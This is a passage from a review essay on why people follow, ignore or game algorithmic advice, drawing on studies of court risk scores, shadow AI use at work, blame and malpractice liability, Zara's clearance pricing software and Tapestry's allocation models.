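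Suppose newspapers criticize a county court for jailing people who cannot afford bail, and a state commission recommends software that scores each defendant's risk of fleeing or being arrested again. The court buys the software and announces that it now uses data to guide its decisions, which satisfies the commission. The judges carry on as before, and nobody checks how often they look at the scores, partly because administrators expect judges to use their own judgment and partly because a low figure would be embarrassing.

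Nobody in this court has to lie, because the administrators assume in good faith that the judges are doing their job properly. Meyer and Rowan considered this kind of good faith "in no way fraudulent", but they took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good. If the scores were misleading, defendants would be better off with judges who ignored them.

The argument also implies that decoupling should be more common in organizations whose work outsiders find harder to judge, such as schools, hospitals and government offices. These organizations depend more on looking proper than a carmaker does, which has to worry about how well its methods work because customers can inspect the car. Meyer and Rowan argued from examples and proposed hypotheses for others to test, but presented no new data.

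The spread of risk scores in American courts fits the first part of their account. Esthappan (2024) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that only twelve US jurisdictions used them for pretrial decisions at the turn of the century, compared with eleven whole states and another 228 counties more recently. Evaluations of the tools' predictions have had mixed results, so proof of accuracy can't be the only reason for their popularity. Courts may still have adopted them sincerely hoping to make better decisions.

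### Newsrooms and courtrooms

Christin applied decoupling to algorithms. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering material on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. The interviewees included reporters, editors, judges, defense attorneys and probation officers.

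The newsrooms had software such as Chartbeat, which showed how many people visited each article, how long they spent on it and how often they shared it. Managers had it installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. Staff in some newsrooms did not use it, and some avoided it on principle. One writer found the figures "kind of stressful" and tried not to look at them much. In the courts, supporters of risk scores hoped to reduce jail overcrowding by identifying low-risk defendants who could go home, but many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores.

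The buffering tactics in *Algorithms in practice* include foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Foot-dragging can be as simple as leaving a program closed. Gaming is harder to spot. In research that Esthappan reviews, court officers adjusted a risk tool's inputs to get a result closer to their own assessment. In an example of open critique, a former prosecutor told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input" and called the input controversial.

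The newsrooms fit Meyer and Rowan's account less well than the courts do. Web traffic is easy to count, and the managers wanted writers to look at it, so the gap between adoption and use seems to have come more from staff resistance than from managers who preferred not to know. A usage log would look the same in either case, but a manager who believes in a tool can try to win the staff over, while an organization that bought it for show has little reason to try.

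### Discretion out of sight

Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, report fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, supporters described prediction software as more objective and efficient than human judgment. But the police and legal professionals who were supposed to use it feared it would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring data. *The uberization of policing* (2020) similarly describes officers struggling to keep control over how much they trust and use predictions.

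Brayne and Christin conclude that the software moves discretion to less visible parts of the organization, rather than replacing it, and that this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Suppose a court officer must record whether a defendant has a stable home. A man who has been sleeping on his sister's sofa for a year could count either way, and the officer's answer decides whether the software rates him as medium or high risk. If the judge then follows the rating, the court's records will show that the judge complied fully with the algorithm, even though the officer's judgment determined the rating. The Dutch police managers were in much the same position as this judge, because their intelligence officers had replaced the software's predictions with their own.

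Decoupling can therefore occur even where staff very rarely override the algorithm. An ethnographer can see this happen by watching the officer fill in the form, but fieldwork in one police department and one court cannot show how often it happens elsewhere.

### Poor tools and new tools

Low use can also have simpler causes, such as a poor tool or staff who have not yet learned to use a new one.

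A risk score can be accurate and still be a poor tool for a judge if it only repeats what is already in the file. In a case study of COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending for US courts, Schwarting describes the score as ambiguous and redundant. A poor tool would also explain the former prosecutor's complaint about inputs at least as well as decoupling does.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate the three explanations:

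| Evidence | Tool bought for show | Poor tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use over several years | Stays low, or rises and falls with official support | Stays low, or falls as staff discover its faults | Rises as staff gain experience |
| Effect of substituting a clearly better tool | Little change in use | Use rises | Little change until staff have practiced with it |
| Decisions of staff randomly assigned to use it | May improve | Do not improve | Improve with practice |
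| Managers' response to low use | Avoid measuring it and keep promoting the tool | Repair, replace or drop the tool | Train staff and keep measuring |

The explanations can also be true at the same time. An organization that buys software to impress outsiders has little reason to pay for a good product, so a poor tool does not rule out decoupling. The best evidence is then the managers' conduct. If they never tested the tool before buying it and don't know how many staff use it, they probably didn't buy it mainly to improve decisions.

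Staff don't always use an algorithm more as time passes. In a Kentucky evaluation that Esthappan cites, judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned. Decoupling would predict this pattern, although the judges may also have been discovering the tool's faults.

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges there overwhelmingly ignore its recommendations, and argues that individual distrust does not explain why. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research emphasizes organizational influences instead. This weakens the poor-tool explanation if it depends on distrust, but judges could still ignore the tool because they find it useless.

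Other evidence suggests that many judges do use the scores. In a national survey that Esthappan also cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. These are self-reports, and judges can agree with a score without relying on it. But more judges reported deciding in line with the recommendations than agreeing with the scores, so some may have followed advice they doubted. Use can also vary from case to case. Judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations with similar formal arrangements to differ widely in practice, so one court's use of scores is a poor guide to how another court uses them.

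### When staff move first

Generative AI has often produced the opposite gap, with staff using tools that their employer has not approved or does not know about. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports that 63% of British workers in a Deloitte survey had used generative AI for work. The survey also found that 31% said they used it without their employer's knowledge, and 17% paid for at least one tool themselves. It covered 25,000 workers in May and June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*.

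News reports don't make clear whether the 31% refers to all workers or only to those who use AI. If it refers to all workers, about half of AI users use it without their employer's knowledge. If it refers only to users, about a fifth of all workers use AI without their employer's knowledge.

Almost one in ten workers in the same survey had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Use that employers didn't know about was two or three times as common, so it was not necessarily forbidden.

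An unenforced ban is a clear case of decoupling. It resembles Meyer and Rowan's example of a No Smoking sign, which helps protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. But practice can't depart from policy when an employer has no policy. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports another survey, of 1,020 employees in May 2026, in which 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Many of these workers are making their own decisions about AI.

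Estimates of unapproved use vary with the question. In the survey of 1,020 employees, 76% had used "personally sourced" tools, some of which their employers may have been happy with. In the same article, an executive at Okta, a security company, said that 52% of workers use unapproved tools. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer tools at work, and that 51% do so every week. Both companies sell products to employers worried about this problem, which is a reason for some caution about their figures.

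An MIT study covered by Fortune (2025) found that employees regularly used personal AI tools at over 90% of companies, while 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. A company could count toward the 90% even if most of its staff never used AI.

All these figures are self-reported, and Woollacott notes that many workers keep quiet about using AI for fear that managers will think it can do their jobs. The employer's own usage log would not correct this underreporting because it covers only the approved tool, so an employee who drafts every report with a personal chatbot appears in it as a non-user.

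Low use of a company's AI is weak evidence that its staff dislike AI, because they may be using other AI tools. Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, even as companies introduce more AI of their own. According to EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* (2026), 21% of people who used self-funded or possibly unapproved tools said these outperformed their company's systems.

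Part of this gap may come from employers' policies lagging behind staff use, rather than from lasting decoupling. In Ireland, the share of companies encouraging the use of generative AI rose from 24% to 46%, according to Deloitte Ireland (2026). In the UK, Deloitte (2024) estimated that 14% of people aged 16 to 75 had used generative AI for work, up by two thirds in a year. The 63% in the 2026 survey refers to workers only, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large difference is hard to explain without rapid growth.

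If managers encourage staff to use an algorithm by rewarding visible use, recorded use could rise without much change in the work. In Deloitte's UK workforce findings for 2026, 81% of leaders, managers and workers worried that colleagues were using AI to appear more productive.

### Why advice experiments miss decoupling

When an experimenter puts the recommendation on the screen and records every response, there is no opportunity for decoupling, because the participant cannot leave the program closed, adjust the inputs or quietly pass the decision to a colleague.

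Experiments that let participants choose whether to open the algorithm's advice would still miss part of decoupling. They would measure how often participants open it, but not what an organization tells outsiders about the algorithm or whether its managers avoid checking how often staff use it.

Experiments could still test the causes of decoupling if the participants were managers. Meyer and Rowan suggested describing different environments to managers and asking them how they would divide their time, to see whether strong outside expectations made the managers less attentive to evaluation. They also proposed testing whether banks would lend more to companies whose plans came with economic projections. In a hospital version, researchers could ask managers to plan the introduction of a diagnostic tool, after telling half of them that insurers expect every hospital to have one. They could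 then compare how much of the budget each group set aside for finding out whether doctors used it.

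## How does the prospect of blame change whether people follow an algorithm?

Meyer and Rowan pointed out that managers can cite economic analyses to defend a plan that failed. A worker can use an algorithm's recommendation in the same way. For example, a loan officer who approved a bad loan on the software's recommendation can show the auditor the score. This suggests that fear of blame makes people follow algorithms, even ones they doubt.

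But the veteran IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's study rejected correct advice partly because they felt more accountable for anything that went wrong if they followed it. An employer that pays for professional judgment may not accept "the computer recommended it" as an excuse, and some mistakes bring more blame than others, regardless of who or what recommended the decision. Fear of blame could therefore also make people override algorithms they trust.

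### The same trust under different rules

Both predictions can be true of the same person. A pretrial officer, for example, advises a judge on whether to release a defendant before trial. Software recommends release or detention, and the officer can pass the recommendation on or override it. Suppose the officer's first judgment differs from the recommendation but, knowing the software's record, the officer thinks there is a 70% chance the recommendation is right.

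An officer who cared only about accuracy would follow it. Now suppose the officer cares only about avoiding blame, which costs up to 10 points per mistake. The expected penalty is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost:

| Which mistakes bring blame | Penalty for following | Penalty for overriding | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes cost 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Follow |
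| A mistaken override costs 10, a mistake made on the software's advice costs 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Follow |
| A mistaken override costs 2, a mistake made on the software's advice costs 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | Override |
| A wrongful release costs 10, a needless detention costs 0, and the software recommends release | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | Override |
| The same costs, but the software recommends detention | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Follow |

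The officer's trust in the software is the same in every row. In general, following is safer when:

chance that the software is right > F / (F + O)

Here F is the penalty for a mistake made by following the software, and O is the penalty for a mistaken override. In the third row the threshold is 10/12, or 83%, so 70% trust is not enough for the officer to follow the software. In the second row it is 2/12, or 17%, so the officer would follow even software that they expected to be wrong four times in five. A researcher who saw only the override rates would probably conclude that the officers in the third row trusted the software less.

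Real officers also care about being right and about what happens to defendants, so blame will shift their decisions without fully determining them.

### Process, outcome and misplaced blame

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for how a decision turned out, from process accountability, where they answer for how they made it. A court could judge the pretrial officer by how many released defendants are arrested again, or by whether the officer checked the facts, considered the score and gave sensible reasons.

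Process accountability protects someone who carefully overrides an algorithm, even if the outcome is bad. But if the court defines a good process as following the software's recommendation, its staff are in the situation described in the second row of the table. So knowing that an organization judges process is not enough to predict what its staff will do with an algorithm.

Accountability doesn't reliably improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when it reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not help. People think more self-critically when they expect, before deciding, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to justify what they have already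 said or done. A loan officer who knows that the manager loves the new software is in a different position, because the officer can easily please the manager by agreeing with the software.

Others may also blame a worker for a failure that the worker barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such workers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, but this protects the technological system rather than a person.

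One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the remaining backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they had to infer its level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error.

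Elish studied accidents and their press coverage, so the cases don't show how workers behave when they expect to be blamed. But a worker who expects blame whether or not they follow the software has a reason to pass the decision to someone else or to record that it wasn't theirs, and pretrial staff in the United States have done both.

### "Let the judge override me"

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. All 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the same risk tool. Officers can override its recommendation to the court if they justify the override in writing, but under state guidelines they should do this in no more than 15% of cases.

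Some officers overrode release recommendations for people charged with rape, murder or child sexual abuse because they feared a public backlash. One officer noted that people charged with child sex offenses often have no criminal record, but did not recommend bond for them "based just on the optics of the charge". Another worried that a released rape defendant would attack someone else and that people would blame the pretrial agency. This officer said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Neither explanation was about the tool's accuracy. Both cases fit the fourth row of the table, where the safe choice for the officer is to recommend detention and let the judge take the risk of release.

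Following the tool did not always protect officers from blame. Staff at one agency had uncomfortable encounters with prosecutors and felt personally blamed for the tool's recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or child sex offenses. The agency began printing a disclaimer on every report that the software had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. If the disclaimer reduces the blame officers face for following the tool, they may override it less often even though their opinion of it has not changed.

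Other overrides had little to do with blame. One officer did not want to release homeless, daily heroin users with no family or friends, fearing they would die. In an override log, this override would look the same as one made to protect the agency's reputation, since both changed the recommendation from release to detention.

Officers also responded to the rules differently. One Virginia officer believed that nobody should override the tool, while an officer in a neighboring jurisdiction overrode it so often that the state questioned him. Officers could also get around the 15% limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without recording an override. A recorded override rate just below 15% could therefore reflect the limit more than officers' opinion of the tool. Riley's interviews show that fear of blame causes some overrides, but they do not measure what share.

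### Judges who need cover

Judges face a similar imbalance. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge may face hostile news coverage and, in two of the four counties, may have to answer to voters. The judges described no comparable scrutiny when they detained someone who could safely have gone home. Judges in one county spoke of a local newspaper rule, which one of them defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow" for today's decision.

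These judges cited a score when it helped them defend a decision. Otherwise, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave their own assessment of the case.

Esthappan emphasizes that scores helped judges justify harsh decisions, but judges could also use them to defend lenient ones. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes doing this when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. The judge could point to the score and the law, and set a bond instead. The admission is fairly credible because it doesn't make the judge look especially good.

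Judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score implied, but if they released someone with a high score who was then arrested again, the score would count against them. The score could therefore make release safer for a judge when it was low and riskier when it was high.

Esthappan cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that found judges were more likely to make harsher decisions than the risk scores suggested after a prominent local event, such as when an unrelated defendant who had been released was arrested for a violent crime. That arrest doesn't affect how accurate the next defendant's score is, so fear of blame is a plausible explanation. But a vivid crime could also make judges overestimate how dangerous other defendants are.

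### Loan committees that expected a score

A randomized trial at a Colombian bank is firmer evidence that a score can change people's behavior without giving them new information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports the trial, which took place at BancaMia, a lender of small sums to businesses that have no audited accounts. A loan officer collects the facts in person, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch. A committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then considers the application. If they cannot decide, they refer it to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, both of which are costly for the bank.

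The trial ran in eight branches for four months. As the committee began discussing each application, a research assistant in the room randomly assigned that application to one of three procedures. In the first, the committee decided as usual, without a credit score. In the second, it saw the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

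Without scores, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores cut this by 4.6 percentage points, or about two fifths. Under the third procedure, 75% of the improvement appeared in the provisional decisions committees made before seeing the score, and they almost never changed those decisions afterwards. The score used only information already in the application file, so the committees had little to learn from it.

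Expecting the score apparently made committees more willing to decide. Members' bonuses did not depend on it, and Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the exact mechanism. Members may have felt safer approving a difficult loan because they could defend themselves with the score if the borrower defaulted. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests they may also have been embarrassed to refer an application to the boss if the score might show it was easy.

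A provisional decision is also easier to make than a binding one, which could explain some of the early improvement. The trial measured whether committees reached a decision, so it does not show that they moved toward the score's assessment of the borrower. Loans in the eight branches defaulted less often than those in comparable branches without scores, so there was no sign that committees neglected their own knowledge to match the score.

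Virginia's officers could use overrides to leave a risky decision to the judge, whereas the Colombian committees left fewer decisions to their managers when they expected a score. An algorithm can affect who takes responsibility for a decision as well as what people decide.

### Jurors who judge doctors

Some legal scholars expected fear of lawsuits to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from an AI, because courts tend to favor standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this reasoning on 2,000 American adults acting as jurors. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants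 rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants, members of the German public and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, instead of on juries. Higher ratings mean less blame:

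| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In all four samples, participants rated doctors who gave the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the eight comparisons. In 2020, participants rated doctors who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice slightly lower than doctors who followed its advice to give a nonstandard dose. The later samples showed no significant difference between these two groups.

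The protection may be getting weaker. Among Americans, the AI's support made a difference of 1.22 points for either dose in 2020, but only 0.42 in 2023. The two studies used different participants and slightly different questions, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

Jurors seem to treat an AI's warning in the same way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI.

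In a follow-up experiment reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain although an AI had flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases, so participants were responding to the process as well as the outcome.

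A record of the doctor's first judgment, like the one kept in judge-advisor experiments, could therefore help show in court that the doctor took care. According to AJMC (2026), it is still unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes a co-author, Grayson Baird, who argues that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because disagreeing with it can be used against them if they are wrong. Suppose a radiologist would receive 19 times as much blame for wrongly dismissing an AI's flag as for wrongly accepting one. A radiologist who cared only about blame would then order more tests whenever the flag had more than a 1 in 20 chance of being right, even if they thought it was 94% likely to be a false alarm. The patient would bear the anxiety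 and discomfort of those tests. In the team's earlier work, mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates, so disclosing those rates might weaken this incentive.

None of these experiments observed a doctor making a decision. They estimate how jurors would react after a patient has been harmed, but as Tobia and colleagues note, the risk of liability also depends on how likely the harm is. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice is dangerous may still be legally safer rejecting it. Jurors' reactions can also affect doctors' decisions only if doctors know about them or work under hospital policies that take them into account. Urbanside's breast radiologists routinely dismissed the AI's marks, so any fear they had of being sued was not enough to make them follow it.

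### Building accountability into an experiment

The evidence does not show that blame generally makes people follow algorithms or override them. Mock jurors tend to accept an AI's support for a decision as a partial defense, but some pretrial officers doubted that a risk score would protect them if a defendant charged with rape attacked someone after release. It is still uncertain how much such fears change decisions at work, because the Colombian trial could not separate fear of blame from other reasons for people's decisions.

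Most advice experiments cannot measure the effect of blame, because their participants answer to nobody. In *Do as AI say*, practicing physicians diagnosed eight patients with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. They knew that participation was anonymous and that they could quit without adverse consequences, so F and O in the formula were both zero. Recruiting more physicians would not have revealed the effect of blame, because none of them had any to fear. Paying participants for accuracy penalizes mistakes, but the penalty is usually the same whether or not they followed the advice, as in the first row of the table.

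An experimenter could give everyone the same advice, then randomly assign some participants to defend every override to a supervisor and others to defend every case in which they followed the advice. If those who had to defend overrides followed the advice more often, trust could not explain the difference.

The choice of supervisor would matter too. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that the people an intelligence analyst answers to may be of the same or higher status, collaborative or adversarial, and open or silent about their own views. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasize the information their audience would accept instead of the most accurate information. This differed considerably from earlier laboratory findings. An experiment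 on pretrial officers would therefore need an audience much like the prosecutors and judges they face at work.

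## How do workload and established routines change use?

Busy people may ignore an algorithm's advice, or they may accept it because that is the quickest way to finish. Researchers have found both reactions, even among people doing the same job with the same software. Urbanside's breast radiologists, who averaged under three minutes per patient, mostly dismissed the AI's marks.

### What a busy person stops doing

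Suppose a shop manager has an hour to set prices, and software recommends a price for each product. With 20 products, the manager has three minutes for each, which is enough to compare the recommendation with recent sales. With 200 products, the manager has 18 seconds for each and can no longer check. To finish on time, the manager could accept every recommendation or use a rule of thumb, such as cutting the price of anything that isn't selling.

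A heavy workload discourages people from checking an algorithm's recommendations, but it does not determine whether they accept or ignore them. A new employee with no rule of thumb for setting prices will probably accept the recommendations, while someone who has set prices the same way for ten years may hardly look at them.

### Zara's clearance sales

Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, had a rule of this kind. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used the company's records to study what happened when Zara introduced pricing software.

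Zara holds a clearance sale at the end of each season that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country, supported by a small committee, decides each week which prices to cut. Products of the same kind that share a price form a category, and the manager has to mark them down together. Prices cannot go back up, and once two categories have the same price, the manager cannot separate them again.

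Before the software was introduced, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. For each category, it gave a predicted run-out time, the remaining stock divided by the current rate of sale. If a category was not predicted to run out before the sale ended, managers usually cut its price. They also cut prices to merge categories and so have fewer prices to set. They generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

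A shop can sometimes earn more by leaving some stock unsold. Suppose it has 100 sweaters left. At €20 each, it would sell 80 and take €1,600. At €15, it would sell all 100 but take only €1,500. A manager following the old rule would cut the price, but one who wants the most revenue should keep it at €20 and accept 20 unsold sweaters.

Zara's new software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In 2008, a pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software gradually in other countries. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

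Often they didn't. These are the results for the winter sale of 2010:

| | Countries with Zara-owned stores | Countries with franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Manager set the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week until stock runs out | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
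| Change in the chance of an override for each extra price category | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Managers of Zara-owned stores had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers were free to ignore it. A common override was to cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone. Managers were more likely to override the software when stock was due to run out late, which is when the old rule called for a cut.

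The software's designers had modeled its screen on the old report, so the run-out time was still prominent. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that this helped keep the old rule in use. Unsold clothes are also easy to see, whereas revenue lost by cutting a price too soon has to be calculated. They acknowledge that they cannot prove from company records which bias caused the overrides.

Nor can the records show reliance, because a manager who set the recommended price may have had it in mind already.

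### Why more prices had opposite effects

Each extra category made managers of Zara-owned stores more likely to override the software and franchise managers slightly less likely to do so. The evidence for franchises is weaker, and extra categories had no clear effect on how far franchise managers departed from the recommended price.

Managers could also use the old rule to reduce their own workload. Suppose a manager has one category of shirts at €20 and another at €15. Cutting the first to €15 merges them, so the manager has one price to set instead of two every week until the sale ends. Accepting the software's advice to keep them apart is quick this week but leaves two prices to set next week. The pilot had shown that merging categories too fast reduced revenue, so managers who overrode the software to save work were probably costing the company money.

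Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest two reasons why franchise managers reacted differently. They may have thought of the software as a tool for complicated cases. They also worked separately, while the managers of Zara-owned stores set their prices at the same headquarters in Spain and may have wanted to prove themselves to one another. The study did not test either explanation. When franchise managers overrode the software, they also tended to end up with fewer categories than it recommended.

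A laboratory experiment found that a heavier workload made people more willing to take advice. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random and waited in line. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

Snyder and colleagues showed participants ratings of four jokes for each customer and asked them to choose which of eight other jokes the customer would like best. Some participants could click a button to select an algorithm's choice. Participants earned more if customers liked the joke and if they received it quickly, counting the time spent in line. In the busy version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average.

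People were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. But *Algorithm Reliance* reports that the advice sped up their work only when both conditions held, even though faster work would have earned them more in every version. Deciding whether to follow an algorithm evidently takes up some of the time it could save.

An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), found that the effect of a heavy workload grew over time, because busy participants got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback on it. So busy people may follow advice more both because they have to hurry and because they have more chances to learn that the advice is good.

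The participants had no established way of recommending jokes, and none of their choices could reduce the number of customers still to come. Zara's managers had a familiar rule that did reduce their future work. An experimenter could recreate more of the managers' situation by letting participants practice their own method for several rounds before introducing the algorithm, and by making some overrides reduce the number of later decisions.

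### Showing managers a different number

In the summer sale of 2011, Zara tried to weaken the old rule by adding the company's main measure of a sale's success to managers' screens. This measure is clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. The change had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations.

A score of 45 is hard to interpret without a comparison. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score for the same products in the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' agreement with the software, which started at 46.4%, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara-owned stores.

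Because Zara made each change everywhere at once, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the Zara-owned stores as a comparison group. Those stores' managers had helped design the changes and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, had begun to consider the revenue score before it appeared on the screen. If the changes also made these managers follow the software more, the estimate of the changes' effect on franchises is too low. But the two groups could have diverged for other reasons, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

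The franchise managers who had followed the software least changed the most. Agreement rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of managers with the lowest earlier rates and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter with the highest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since managers with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Regression would not explain why the franchise average rose.

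Even after both changes, managers set the recommended price less than 70% of the time on average. The company had made its goal easier to understand, but managers could still cut a price to clear stock or to have one fewer price to set.

### When staff can see how the model works

Helping staff understand an algorithm can make them more likely to second-guess it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

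For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Employees could understand how the simple model produced its recommendations, but not how the machine-learning model did. When they felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often, and their decisions turned out better.

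The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 people, including ten of the decision makers. When the simple model recommended something unexpected, employees looked for the reason and often came up with a story that justified overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the employees believed they understood the process better than they did.

Suppose a store sold 10, 10 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the model gives the latest week half the weight and the others a quarter each. It recommends sending 15. An employee can see that the 20 raised the figure, decide that it was a fluke and send only 10. An employee who could not tell how the model reached 15 would have had no particular sales figure to question. Overruling the simple model will sometimes be right, but where the two models performed about equally well, it led to more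 empty shelves and lower sales.

This seems to conflict with the findings from Urbanside, where a radiologist rejected an unexplained bone age because she could not check it, and from the Dutch police, whose intelligence officers lost confidence in predictions they could not explain. Tapestry's employees, however, knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model, which may have reassured them in place of an explanation. The experiment cannot separate the effect of colleagues' involvement from that of interpretability, because the models differed in both, and also in how much data they used.

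Tapestry's result is consistent with Zara's experience because the two companies made different things easier to understand. Zara made the measure of success easier to interpret, which gave managers a reason to stop concentrating on stock. Tapestry's simple model let employees see the calculation, which made it easier for them to find reasons to keep their own view.

### Rebuilding the routine in Swedish breast screening

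Staff at Zara and Tapestry could largely carry on as before, because the software only added a recommendation to decisions they were already making. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, the AI also determined how many radiologists would examine each mammogram.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programs, to reduce the chance of missing a cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one organized around an AI system.

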